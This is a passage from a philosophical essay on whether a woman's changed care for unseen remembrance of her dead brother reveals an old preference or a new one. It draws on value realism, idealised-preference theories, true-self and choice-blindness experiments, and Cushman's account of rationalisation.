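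Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests whether past values survive in this way. She infers it from research suggesting that people store such divisions in memory and that memories are often slow to update. Her conclusion also goes further than the example requires. The layout of a menu affects what Masha eats too, and we wouldn't count it among her values. If Masha merely noticed that her soup contained both meat and milk, she would seem to have kept a habit of sorting food. If it bothered her a little, Aronowitz would have a better case for calling her ambivalent.

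Ana too may still use some old divisions. As the anniversary approaches, she may ask herself who will ring this year rather than who will remember. She says she now cares about both, but asking who will ring makes her think first of the friends who keep in touch, so she may overlook an old schoolfriend who thinks of her brother every year but never calls.

Habits of noticing can also influence what a person values. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. Zaid picks up the habit of noticing what is good or bad for birds, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them, although she isn't sure that others will agree. Similarly, Ana's mother might have taken her to the cemetery as a child and always pointed out which graves had visitors, so that Ana learned to see the difference long before it mattered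 to her. If her diary from the year of the funeral lists the mourners who had known her brother separately from those who came for her sake, she was already drawing a distinction that she says she didn't care about.

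## Change as the discovery of true preferences

Ana sometimes says that she must have cared about the candle all along. An old diary that listed her brother's friends separately from her own would be weak evidence for this, because people can draw a distinction without caring about it.

At 45, Ana gives blood and learns that her blood group is O negative, as it was when she was 25. The test would have given a different result if her group had been different, and any competent laboratory would have reported O negative. Discovering a preference similarly requires a fact about what she preferred at 25, evidence that tracks this fact, and a result that does not depend on the route she took to reach it. Some routes may tell her nothing, just as a laboratory may lose a sample. But if one sensible route would have convinced her that she had always cared about unseen remembrance, and another that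 she never had, she could not treat either conviction as a test result.

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what kind of fact this could be, and some doubt that there is one.

### Value that was there to be seen

Perhaps Ben's candle was worth caring about at every age, and Ana has learned to see this. Value realists think that valuable things are valuable in themselves, and that people find this value rather than create it by caring.

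One difficulty is that people often value different things without anyone seeming to be wrong. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because he loves dancing, while Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. If value is out in the world, it is odd that the two men don't see the same thing. Thomas Nagel, a realist about much else, wrote that one would have to be "dotty" to think the value of such personal pursuits lies in the objects.

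Kirwin replies that people differ in what they are able to see. When several people walk into a professor's study, the janitor notices a banana skin in with the waste paper, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective notices that someone has cleaned the room unusually well. All of these things are really there. Similarly, Kirwin suggests, people have different kinds of "value-expertise", often because of accidents such as sharp hearing or a musical home. Someone who gets nothing from classical music is missing something but isn't mistaken, just as a colour-blind person isn't mistaken about colour.

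Kirwin thinks this account fits the experience of coming to value something. When she began to like Mark Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a strange depth she had been unable to see. She admits that we should be suspicious if every change felt like an improvement, because people might be impressed by whatever they like now. But some changes feel like losses. She enjoyed difficult art-house films in her twenties and now watches crime dramas. She still believes the films are good, much as one believes a witness, but she has lost the patience to see it for herself.

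Ana's story fits this account quite well. At 25 she said that unseen kindness made no difference to her, and that could have been true, because she couldn't yet see what was good about it. On this account, though, the fact she has discovered is about the candle. Kirwin's account doesn't require that she preferred anything about unseen candles at 25. A realist can therefore say both that Ana has discovered a value and that her fundamental preferences have changed.

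The account also makes it hard for Ana to check her result. Kirwin says that a student who sees small pink elephants among the orchids has no special expertise, because there are no elephants. Someone else can confirm that by looking. But if Ana's cousin finds secret candles mawkish, Ana can say that her cousin is missing something, and her cousin can say that Ana is seeing something that isn't there. Kirwin doesn't try to settle such disputes. She aims to show that realists can accept differences between people, and offers no independent argument for realism.

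Realists can accept that different experiences lead people to discover different values. Kirwin thinks some kinds of expertise about value may even exclude one another. With different experiences, Ana might never have learned to see any value in the candle, and could still have been right about all the value she did see.

### A valuation behind the feelings

John Wentworth and David Lorell look inside a person for the fact about what that person values. In an earlier essay, they proposed that people treat their feelings of reward as evidence about what they value. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they ask whether there is anything for those feelings to be evidence of.

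Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists anywhere else, but a viewer can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. They count the squirgle as a thing because describing one object is much shorter than listing the pictures one by one. Similarly, they say that a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes the reward signals in her brain. They accept that human reward signals might turn out to have no such description.

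The analogy gives them a way to tell a change of values from a change of belief. If the old pictures show one squirgle and the new ones show another, the squirgle has changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch, goes back to the old pictures and finds it there too, only her beliefs have changed. Similarly, they say, pregnancy and ageing can change what a person values. But someone who thinks he wants power, and then finds he can't bear to trample on people to get it, may realise he would have felt the same at any time.

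We can make the test more exact by counting the bits of information that each description needs. Let *D* be the record of Ana's feelings, *V* a single valuation that she held throughout, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ two valuations with a change at time *t*. *L* is the length of a description. The single valuation is the better description if

*L*(*V*) + *L*(*D* | *V*) < *L*(*V*₁) + *L*(*V*₂) + *L*(*t*) + *L*(*D* | *V*₁, *V*₂, *t*).

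Suppose, with invented numbers, that each valuation takes 20 bits to write down, the date of a change takes 5, and each feeling that a description gets wrong takes another 5. Two valuations with a change at age 35 fit everything in Ana's record and take 20 + 20 + 5 = 45 bits. The single valuation "I want people to remember my brother, seen or unseen" takes 20 bits, plus 5 for each time in her twenties when the thought of unseen remembrance did not move her. If there were three such times, the single valuation takes 35 bits, which is less than 45, and Ana has made a discovery. If there were eight, it takes 60 bits and her values have changed.

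This proposal gives us a fact about Ana at 25 and some idea of how to look for it. It also limits how freely we can posit hidden values. In a comment on the essay, a reader brings up rats that normally dislike very salty water but like it when their bodies are short of salt. The reader would say the rats have always valued keeping their bodies in balance. The reply is that this is right if a single valuation describes the rats' responses more briefly than two would.

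There is much less evidence about Ana than about the rats. At 25 she had many feelings about the soup and the letters, but these fit both descriptions equally well. Only the rare occasions when she thought about unseen remembrance can distinguish between them.

Ana might also want to discount some of those occasions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if half the screen suddenly turns blue, we conclude that the television is faulty, not that the squirgle has turned half blue. They would likewise treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal. Ana could therefore say that her coldness at 25 doesn't count because grief had numbed her, but her cousin could say the same of Ana's warmth now, on the grounds that middle age has made her sentimental. One critic of the theory thinks that nothing could settle such a dispute, because there is no real object behind the screen to compare with the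 picture.

A defender can answer that useful quantities are often somewhat uncertain. Even if we knew the speed of every particle in a gas, we could only estimate its temperature, but with billions of particles the estimate would be extremely good. Ana's diary is more like a gas with three particles, where the estimate would be poor.

Another reader of the essay objects that what a person comes to value can depend on the people around her. A child whose playmates admire hard work may come to feel good whenever she does her duty. If her parents had encouraged her to solve puzzles instead, she might have come to love flashes of insight. A compact valuation could describe her feelings in either case, but it would be strange to say that she had discovered it. The commenter who discussed ant larvae would posit nothing hidden, and would say only that Ana did not care about the candle before and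 now does.

### What Ana would prefer if she knew more

We could also look for Ana's true preference in what she *would* have wanted at 25 if she had been better informed. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences, which appear in her behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from her "true" ones. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

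The philosopher Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual, uninformed self to want, and the answer is clear fluids.

This refinement matters in Ana's case because a fully informed Ana would know whether Ben lights the candle, so it would no longer be an unobserved object for her. From her feelings about it, we might learn only how she responds to kindnesses she knows about. On Railton's approach, we can ask what the informed Ana would want for the Ana who will never find out.

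In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith added that a fully rational person would also make her desires more coherent and unified. He thought that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to happen in any given circumstances. If so, Ana's route would make no difference in the end. Smith argued that our ordinary talk of reasons presupposes this convergence. He took some encouragement from the moral agreement people have already reached through argument, though many philosophers are less hopeful.

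The discovery claim is most plausible when it relies on only a modest idealisation. Suppose Ana at 25 wanted people to be kind to her and her brother, and had never considered that she might not learn of some kindnesses. If an afternoon's thought would have led her to take back her remark about unseen kindness, we could reasonably say she didn't know what she wanted. But if it would have taken a second bereavement and two decades of anniversaries, it is hard to see why the resulting preference was already hers at 25.

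Ana at 45 is also a poor guide to what a well-informed Ana of 25 would have wanted. She has learned a lot since she was 25, but she has also aged, forgotten things and grown used to her habits. An idealisation is supposed to keep only the learning.

### The order of experience

In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that full information is much harder to make sense of than it sounds. We can learn some things about a life only by living it, so a person who wanted to compare two lives would have to experience both. If she lived them one after the other, the earlier life would affect how she experienced the later one. Sobel points out that some experiences also require ignorance. Someone who has already tried dozens of ways of life can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has known no other. We might let her forget each life before she starts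 the next and give her all the memories back at the end, but Sobel doubts that anyone would be fit to judge after that.

Rosati adds that people respond to information according to their character, and that so much experience would change anyone's character. Ana at 25 might find the informed Ana so unlike herself that she saw no reason to accept the informed Ana's verdict. We could decide in advance that the informed Ana must stay patient and warm, but then our choice of traits would affect the verdict.

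The order of two experiences could change which of two things Ana prefers. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be how much she cares about unseen acts, and suppose it starts at 0. Reading her brother's letters moves *w* halfway towards 1, because they describe kindnesses that nobody knew about. Learning that a trusted friend only pretended to visit his grave moves *w* halfway towards 0, because she decides to rely on what she can see. If she reads the letters first, *w* rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If she learns of the pretence first, *w* stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. Suppose an unseen candle is worth 10*w* to her and a cheerful card from Ben is worth 4. She then prefers the card after the first sequence (2.5 against 4) and the candle after the second (5 against 4).

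If the order in which the evidence arrives affects Ana's verdict, she is not simply learning a fact by the rules of probability theory. Under those rules, the probability of a hypothesis given two pieces of evidence is the same whichever arrives first. She may still have had a definite preference at 25, since people also weigh ordinary evidence badly, but her verdict would be poor evidence of it.

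### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been drawn to idealising views himself, thinks these difficulties go deeper. Our beliefs, habits and desires are thoroughly tangled, so we can't give a person more information and check that her utility function stayed the same, as we could if it were written in a slot in her head. Nor can we require the idealising procedure to leave her values unchanged, because it was supposed to determine what they are.

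Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who hasn't read it may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will say that it opened her eyes. Full information would seem to include the novel, but it isn't obvious that an altruist's true values are those she would have after reading it.

Letting the person choose the procedure might not solve the problem, because she could be torn about that too, or choose badly. It is also unclear why her wishes about how to reflect should overrule her more ordinary desires. Saying that she should use the procedure she would choose after proper reflection is circular, because we would already need to know which procedure counts as proper. Nor is it enough that she would approve of the results afterwards, because successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

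Carlsmith allows that different procedures may agree on many things. For example, almost no version of himself that he would see as an improvement wants to spend its life eating bricks. Similarly, most sensible ways of informing the young Ana might have led her to object to a friend who only pretended to mourn, but they could still have led her to different views about an unseen candle.

Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks the decision is up to the agent. What she would come to value under certain conditions is one more fact for her to respond to, and she is free to reject the self she would have become. He admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

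Ana's age when she chooses the procedure also matters for the discovery claim. At 45 she can endorse one that treats twenty anniversaries as having taught her something, though at 25 she might have endorsed one that treated them as having worn her down. The claim is about what she preferred at 25, when she hadn't chosen any procedure. If she chooses one now, she is deciding how to understand her younger self rather than finding out what her younger self wanted.

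### Practice and the wording of questions

Economists and psychologists have had a related dispute about much smaller preferences. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through practice. In his account, their first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and erratic, but they settle on what they want after repeated choices with real stakes and feedback. A new customer at a restaurant may order badly and know what she likes a year later. The psychologist Paul Slovic had argued in 1995 that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and that how they are asked helps create it.

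The best evidence for Slovic's view comes from experiments with gambles. One bet might offer a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and another an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Their average payoffs are almost equal. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Plott and David Grether suspected that such experiments were flawed, so they ran more careful ones, published in 1979, and found the same reversal.

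McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe a simpler case in which a professor announces that he will give a poetry reading. Students who are first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend think of it as a better experience than students who are first asked whether they would attend if someone paid them $10. In the original work, by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the first group offered more money for a longer reading, and the second wanted more money to sit through one. Both groups gave orderly answers, although they disagreed about whether the reading was pleasant or unpleasant.

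So Ana's consistency doesn't show that she is reporting an old preference. Someone may once have asked her to choose between the candle without the belief and the belief without the candle, and she may have made up her mind on the spot and stuck to her answer since.

Plott's supporters can point out that experience sometimes removes the anomalies. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu repeatedly traded with people whose answers about gambles were inconsistent, so that these people lost money each time, and the reversals largely stopped. But these people may only have learned to be consistent when inconsistency cost them money, so the result doesn't show that they held their later preferences before the trading began.

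Practice of this kind can't help Ana much anyway, because she never finds out whether Ben lit the candle, whereas the new customer at the restaurant gets to taste what she orders. If another friend confessed to years of secret visits to the grave, Ana would learn how she feels about a secret that has come out, not about one that stays hidden. She can still vary the question. She might consider how much trouble she would take to give Ben a free evening on the anniversary, and how large a favour would persuade her to keep him busy. If her answers are consistent even on new questions, she probably has a settled preference now, but we still wouldn't know how long she has had it.

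McCoy and Ullman mainly discuss L. A. Paul's work on experiences that transform people's preferences, and they point out that people may have had no stable preferences to transform. Similarly, if nobody had ever made Ana think about unseen remembrance, she may have been neither for it nor indifferent to it at 25. Her remark that it made no difference to her could have been as much a product of the moment as anything she has said since.

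### Growing into a value

Ana may have neither found a finished preference nor made one up. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, a student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so she can't be acting out of love for it, but she isn't just after a good mark either. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that the student herself sees it as a stand-in for a better reason she expects to have later. She has some sense of what is good about the music and knows that her understanding is incomplete.

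On Callard's account, we should judge the music student's efforts by the values of the person she is trying to become, who will better understand what those efforts were for. The student didn't have those values all along, but she doesn't invent them either, since she may work hard and still fail to see what others see in the music.

Aspiration would describe Ana's change if she had set out to change, say because at 30 she suspected that people who looked after strangers' graves understood something she didn't, and began clearing leaves to learn it. It wouldn't if she picked up the habit while thinking about other things and the new concern grew without her noticing. Even a real aspirant can go wrong, because recruits to a cult also begin with an inkling and later feel that they understand what it was about. We therefore can't rely on the later self's approval alone.

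Charles Taylor described a less deliberate process in essays from the 1970s. People often begin with a confused sense that something matters and then try to put it into words, which Taylor called articulation. Finding the words changes the feeling, so a man who comes to think of his vague unease as shame no longer feels quite the same unease. But Taylor insisted that people can deceive themselves about what they feel, and that some descriptions are more faithful than others, even though the feeling is not fully formed until someone describes it.

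Suppose that Ana really did lose her temper at 25 when her cousin said that nobody would think of her brother in ten years. At the time, she thought her cousin was being unkind to her. At 45, she says she was afraid that people would forget her brother. On Taylor's view, her outburst may not have been definite enough to express either a preference for unseen remembrance or a preference for visible remembrance alone. Her later description made it more definite, but some descriptions, such as "I was hungry", would have been false.

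Taylor's idea probably fits Ana better than Callard's, because it doesn't require her to have had a plan. But it gives her a less definite discovery than a blood test would. She might equally have described the outburst as a fear of being left alone with her grief, and gone on to care more about company than about candles. If both descriptions were faithful to what she felt, the one she chose affected what she came to value. It would then be only partly true that she cared all along, and no further evidence about her twenties would show it to be wholly true or false.

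### Why a welcome change feels like a discovery

Ana may not be troubled by any of this, because she feels as if she has discovered something. Psychologists have found a reason to be careful with that feeling. Most readers of *A Christmas Carol* think the generous Scrooge at the end is the real one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people generally see someone's "true self" in changes for the better.

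In the first study, 130 people read twelve short descriptions of somebody who had changed. Four of the changes were morally good, such as a neglectful father becoming a caring one, four were morally bad, such as a caring father becoming neglectful, and four were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from other people, or from neither. They were much more likely to choose the true self when the change was good than when it was bad.

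The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or somebody who denied global warming starting to support the environment. The 201 participants rated how strongly they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to change, which is very close to what Ana says about herself. Liberals and conservatives each tended to agree more when the change was toward their own politics.

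Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The table gives each effect size as a partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the kind of change, after allowing for other factors in the design. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
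|---|---|---|
| Good and bad changes, choosing between selves | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good and bad changes, rating on a scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Changes that do and don't match the reader's politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effects in the first study shrank, as often happens when researchers repeat a small experiment with many more people, but they remained large. The political effect became much larger. Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent instead of making everyone choose a side, which they had expected to make the test more accurate. American politics may also have been more divided in 2022, when they collected their data. People were also slightly more likely to see the true self in a change they thought fit social norms, but this link was weaker, with correlations mostly between about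 0.1 and 0.3.

Whether we approve of a thing can even affect whether we think someone values it. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, trace this to the same belief that people are good deep down. So when friends agree with Ana that she has always cared about the dead, their agreement may show mainly that they approve of caring about the dead.

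People make the same judgement about strangers, which counts against vanity as the explanation. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* uses this point against the suggestions that belief in a good true self protects our reputations or reflects an inflated view of our own abilities. Psychologists are mostly sceptical or agnostic about whether anybody has a true self, according to *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*.

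These experiments are about mostly dramatic changes in other people. Christy (2016) looked at how people see themselves, and found in three experiments that people who thought about immoral behaviour felt they knew themselves less well. The result generally held after controlling for self-esteem. If Ana feels she knows herself better at 45, that may be partly because she thinks better of herself.

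We can estimate how strong Ana's feeling of discovery is as evidence. Suppose that discovery is initially as likely as not, and that a real discovery would feel like one 90% of the time. If a change she approves of would feel like a discovery 80% of the time even when it wasn't, her feeling raises the probability of discovery only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If changes that weren't discoveries felt that way only 20% of the time, the probability would rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The true-self experiments suggest that the first calculation is closer to the truth, although they don't give us the exact figures. Ana's explanation of why she changed may not help much either, since choice-blindness experiments have found that people sometimes sincerely explain choices they never made.

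A realist could reply that approval isn't always a source of error. If remembering the dead really is good, Ana may approve of her change because she now sees that remembering them is good. But that would be a discovery about remembrance, and it wouldn't settle what she wanted at 25.

Ana can check whether her feeling is more than approval by thinking about other changes she welcomes. Suppose she is also far more patient than she was at 25 and is very glad about it, but readily says she used to have no patience. Then she doesn't call every welcome change a discovery, and it would be worth asking her cousin what happened at the funeral.

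## Change as over-fitting a model of oneself

Ana's cousin may doubt that Ana has changed at all. On this view, Ana still cares about the kindnesses she can see, as she did at 25, and only her idea of herself is different. She looked back over twenty years of anniversaries and concluded that she wants people to honour the dead. She then applied this conclusion to Ben's candle, although she heard nothing about it in those years.

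### A curve through every point

Suppose a shopkeeper sells 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 umbrellas in five consecutive weeks and wants to predict her sales in the sixth. The straight line that best fits these figures misses every one of them, by up to 1.2 umbrellas, and predicts sales of about 5. A more flexible curve, a fourth-degree polynomial, passes exactly through all five points but predicts sales of minus 24.

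The curve does so badly because it fits every wobble in the sales as if it were part of the pattern, including the one caused by a customer buying presents. Statisticians call this over-fitting. They usually check for it by fitting the model to some of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

Some of the evidence behind Ana's self-model is accidental. She may have cleared the neighbouring grave the first time because she already had the rake in her hand. She may have wept on the tenth anniversary because she had slept badly, and an aunt may have called her the faithful one of the family simply to be kind. If Ana takes all of these events as evidence of devotion, her self-model will fit her past very well but may predict her future behaviour badly. As McCoy and Ullman note, people tend to give too much weight to dispositions and too little to circumstances when they explain behaviour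 or predict their own.

Unlike the umbrella curve, Ana's theory, "I want people to honour the dead", is about as simple as a theory of oneself could be. The risk lies in applying it beyond the cases it was based on. Even the shopkeeper's sensible straight line implies that in ten years she will be selling more than 400 umbrellas a week. Statisticians would call that extrapolation, but in Ana's case it resembles over-fitting. Every time she remembers people honouring her brother, there was some sign that they had done so. If that was only because those were the cases she happened to hear about, she can't assume that a theory that fits them will also fit a candle that gives no sign.

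### Thirty choices that settle nothing

We can make the problem exact with two models of Ana. In model W, she cares that the dead are honoured, and in model E, she cares about signs that they are. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose Ana begins by thinking the two models equally likely, and then goes through thirty of her past choices. She thanked the friends who wrote, went to a memorial concert and kept in touch with people who mentioned her brother. In each case the fact and the sign came together, so she was as likely to choose as she did under W as under E. By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the odds on W by

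P(choice | W) / P(choice | E),

which here is 1. Multiplying by 1 thirty times leaves the odds where they were, so the probability of W is still 0.5. Ana may feel that she has thirty pieces of evidence for W, but she has none that favours it over E.

Now suppose that she takes Ben's evening shift on the anniversary and expects never to hear whether he lit the candle. Say the probability that she would do this is 0.8 if W is true and 0.1 if E is true. The probability of W then rises to

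(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

If she merely says she cares about the unseen candle, we learn much less. Someone who wants only signs might sincerely say the same, because she finds the thought of the candle comforting. If the probability that she says this is 0.8 under W and 0.6 under E, hearing it raises the probability of W only to about 0.57.

| Evidence | Probability if W is true | Probability if E is true | Probability of W afterwards |
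|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty choices in which sign and fact coincided | Same as under E | Same as under W | 0.50 |
| Ana says she cares about the unseen candle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Ana takes Ben's shift and expects no news | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

Outweighing one shift would take eight independent avowals, and Ana's eighth mostly repeats her first. Her statement that she would choose the candle without the belief over the belief without the candle is also an avowal. The shift is not conclusive either. If we think a woman who wanted only signs might well take the shift to feel devoted, we should raise the 0.1 to perhaps 0.5, and W then reaches only 0.62.

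Setting some of the evidence aside won't help Ana choose between W and E. She could ask a stranger to read her diary up to her fortieth birthday, form a theory of her, and predict what she did in the next five years. A theory that relied on the rake or the bad night's sleep would probably fail this test. But W and E would both pass it, unless those five years included a choice like the shift. Such choices are rare, because remembrance that leaves no sign can't enter Ana's memory as evidence. She can learn which model is right only from what she does when she expects no news.

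### Watching oneself act

Ana may need evidence of this sort even if she thinks she can simply look inward. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people are worse at looking inward than they suppose. According to his self-perception theory, they often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by noticing what they do. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, adds that Bem expected people to explain their behaviour readily in terms of beliefs and desires, since others reward them for doing so.

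Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence for a similar view in 1977. In one of their own studies, they asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are often unaware of what causes their behaviour and explain it with everyday theories about why anyone would act that way, and that even people who give the right explanation have usually inferred it.

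Bem's theory supports the cousin's account in another way, because he held that only people's *perceived* attitudes change. If he was right, Ana could watch herself tending graves and revise her self-model without coming to value anything new. Leon Festinger's rival theory of cognitive dissonance implies that tending the graves could have changed her values. Festinger thought that people find it unpleasant when their actions clash with their beliefs and desires. Since they can't undo an action, they remove the clash by actually changing what they believe or want.

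Cushman thinks the evidence favours real change. People who have chosen one of two similar objects afterwards rate it more highly and are more likely to choose it again. The repeat choice would be surprising if they had merely revised their opinion of themselves. But a person who acts on her opinion of herself might also choose it again, so this evidence doesn't completely rule out Bem's view.

### Answers that people never gave

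If people infer their attitudes from what they have done, false evidence about what they did should be able to mislead them. By 2006, Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing its work, and they had begun one themselves.

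Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly switched the photographs and gave participants the face they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring that face. The researchers called this choice blindness. *The Psychologist* reports that Johansson's interviews with participants afterwards counted against the possibility that they had noticed the switch but were too polite to object.

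A preference between two strangers' faces is slight compared with Ana's care for her brother's memory, which she has had for half her life. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used the same trick on political opinions, which people might be expected to know better. In their first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university rated their agreement with twelve political proposals, such as returning control of schools to the state, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that a supporter of a proposal now appeared to oppose it. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers aloud, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants could change any answer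 they thought was wrong.

Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own, and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had held the original opinion confidently. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also made more corrections, but people who took a greater interest in politics did not.

The researchers asked about the same proposals a few minutes later and again after about a week. Where participants had accepted an altered answer, their new answers moved towards it. The combined results imply that answers shifted by about 20 points after a few minutes among those who had only confirmed the altered answer, and by about 30 among those who had explained it. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

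These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because participants decided which alterations to accept and may have accepted those to their least settled opinions, which could have been easier to change. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is safer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, a single false impression still had a large effect, shifting people's answers by about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by between 5 and 7 after a week.

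The claim that giving reasons strengthens the effect is less secure. Participants who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have concerned especially weak opinions. Across all the altered answers, participants who gave reasons shifted slightly more in both experiments, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were irrational. An answer on your own form is good evidence that you gave it, and it is reasonable to weigh that against your memory. The average shift a few minutes later was roughly what you would expect from people who gave the form and their memory equal weight. Ana does something similar if she finds a tender sentence about unseen kindness in an old notebook and believes it, although she copied it from a novel.

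These experiments still differ from Ana's case. The participants were mostly students, the follow-up lasted a week, and the questions concerned particular policies. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week. They also leave open whether people could become more altruistic by accepting and defending a false belief about their own values, which is closer to what the cousin thinks has happened to Ana.

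### Does choosing change a preference or reveal it?

A much older line of research suggests that people's choices can affect what they like even when nobody deceives them. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, let them choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then asked them to rate the goods again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this widening gap as evidence that choosing changes preferences, and many of them repeated the experiment.

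Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out in 2010 that the gap could widen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's liking for a toaster is 6 and for a radio is 4. Her ratings are a little erratic, and the first time she gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster because she does like it better. If her second ratings are accurate, they will be 6 and 4, and the gap will have grown from 0 to 2. The experimenter concludes that choosing the toaster made her like it more, but the choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

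This is a smaller version of the question about Ana's change. Suppose that at 30 she turned down a party because it fell on the anniversary, and that she has cared more about the day ever since. Turning it down may have made her care, or it may have been the first clear sign that she already did.

Some experimenters have tried to separate the two effects by asking a comparison group to rate everything twice *before* choosing. The choice can't have caused any change in that group's ratings, so the experimenters can see how much of the widening gap is due to noise. On the whole, these experiments have still found that choosing changes preferences, but only modestly.

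Cushman describes another design, in which experimenters trick people into believing they made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Since they chose nothing, the supposed choice can't reveal what they prefer, yet those who think they chose Greece come to like it more. In later work with this method, the effect lasted two to three years.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, cite such experiments against Chen and Risen. They also show that Chen and Risen's proof is incorrect as it stands, though they recover part of the result. The older experiments are still open to the objection, because the toaster example doesn't depend on a general theorem. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) takes up the same dispute, and its title is probably the best short answer. So a person who treats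 each of her choices as revealing what she already wanted will be right about some and wrong about others, and she won't be able to feel which are which.

### Rationalisation as a useful fiction

Cushman asks why people would change their beliefs and desires to suit what they have already done, since this seems to make mistakes worse. If someone wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but absent-mindedly walks into the living room, it won't help her to decide that she never wanted cookies.

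Cushman answers that much of our behaviour comes from instinct, habit and conformity to social norms rather than from reasoning, but is not mistaken. Evolution, experience and culture have mostly shaped these influences to be useful, so they contain information that our reasoning may lack. We can recover this information by asking which beliefs and desires would have made our action rational, and then adopting them.

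One of his examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for babies, but the women who avoid them don't know exactly why, and are mainly following a norm. Suppose one of them explains her behaviour by concluding that the food must be dangerous. That belief didn't cause her to avoid the food, but it is true, and she can now use it to decide what to feed a sick relative.

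A person can also acquire useful desires like this. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving may do so only because it has tended to win her points. If she concludes that she wants to attack while her opponent is off balance, she has a new goal that she can pursue in situations her habit doesn't cover.

Cushman compares the process to Bayesian inference. If *a* is the action and *D* a set of beliefs and desires that might explain it, then

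P(*D* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *D*) × P(*D*).

Someone who recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by a belief that snakes bite or by a belief that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make sense of the recoil, but the second has a tiny prior probability, P(*D*), so she adopts the first. According to Cushman, the purpose of this calculation is to construct beliefs and desires that she did not have before, although it looks like an attempt to find out what moved her. He writes that the result is "not a discovery, but a fiction".

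In this version of Ana's story, her mother taught her to leave a cemetery tidier than she found it, and she clears the neighbouring grave because that is what one does. One spring she asks herself why she bothers, and concludes that she must care whether people honour the dead. She is wrong at that moment, but she then adopts the desire that would have explained her raking, and finds that it also applies to Ben's candle.

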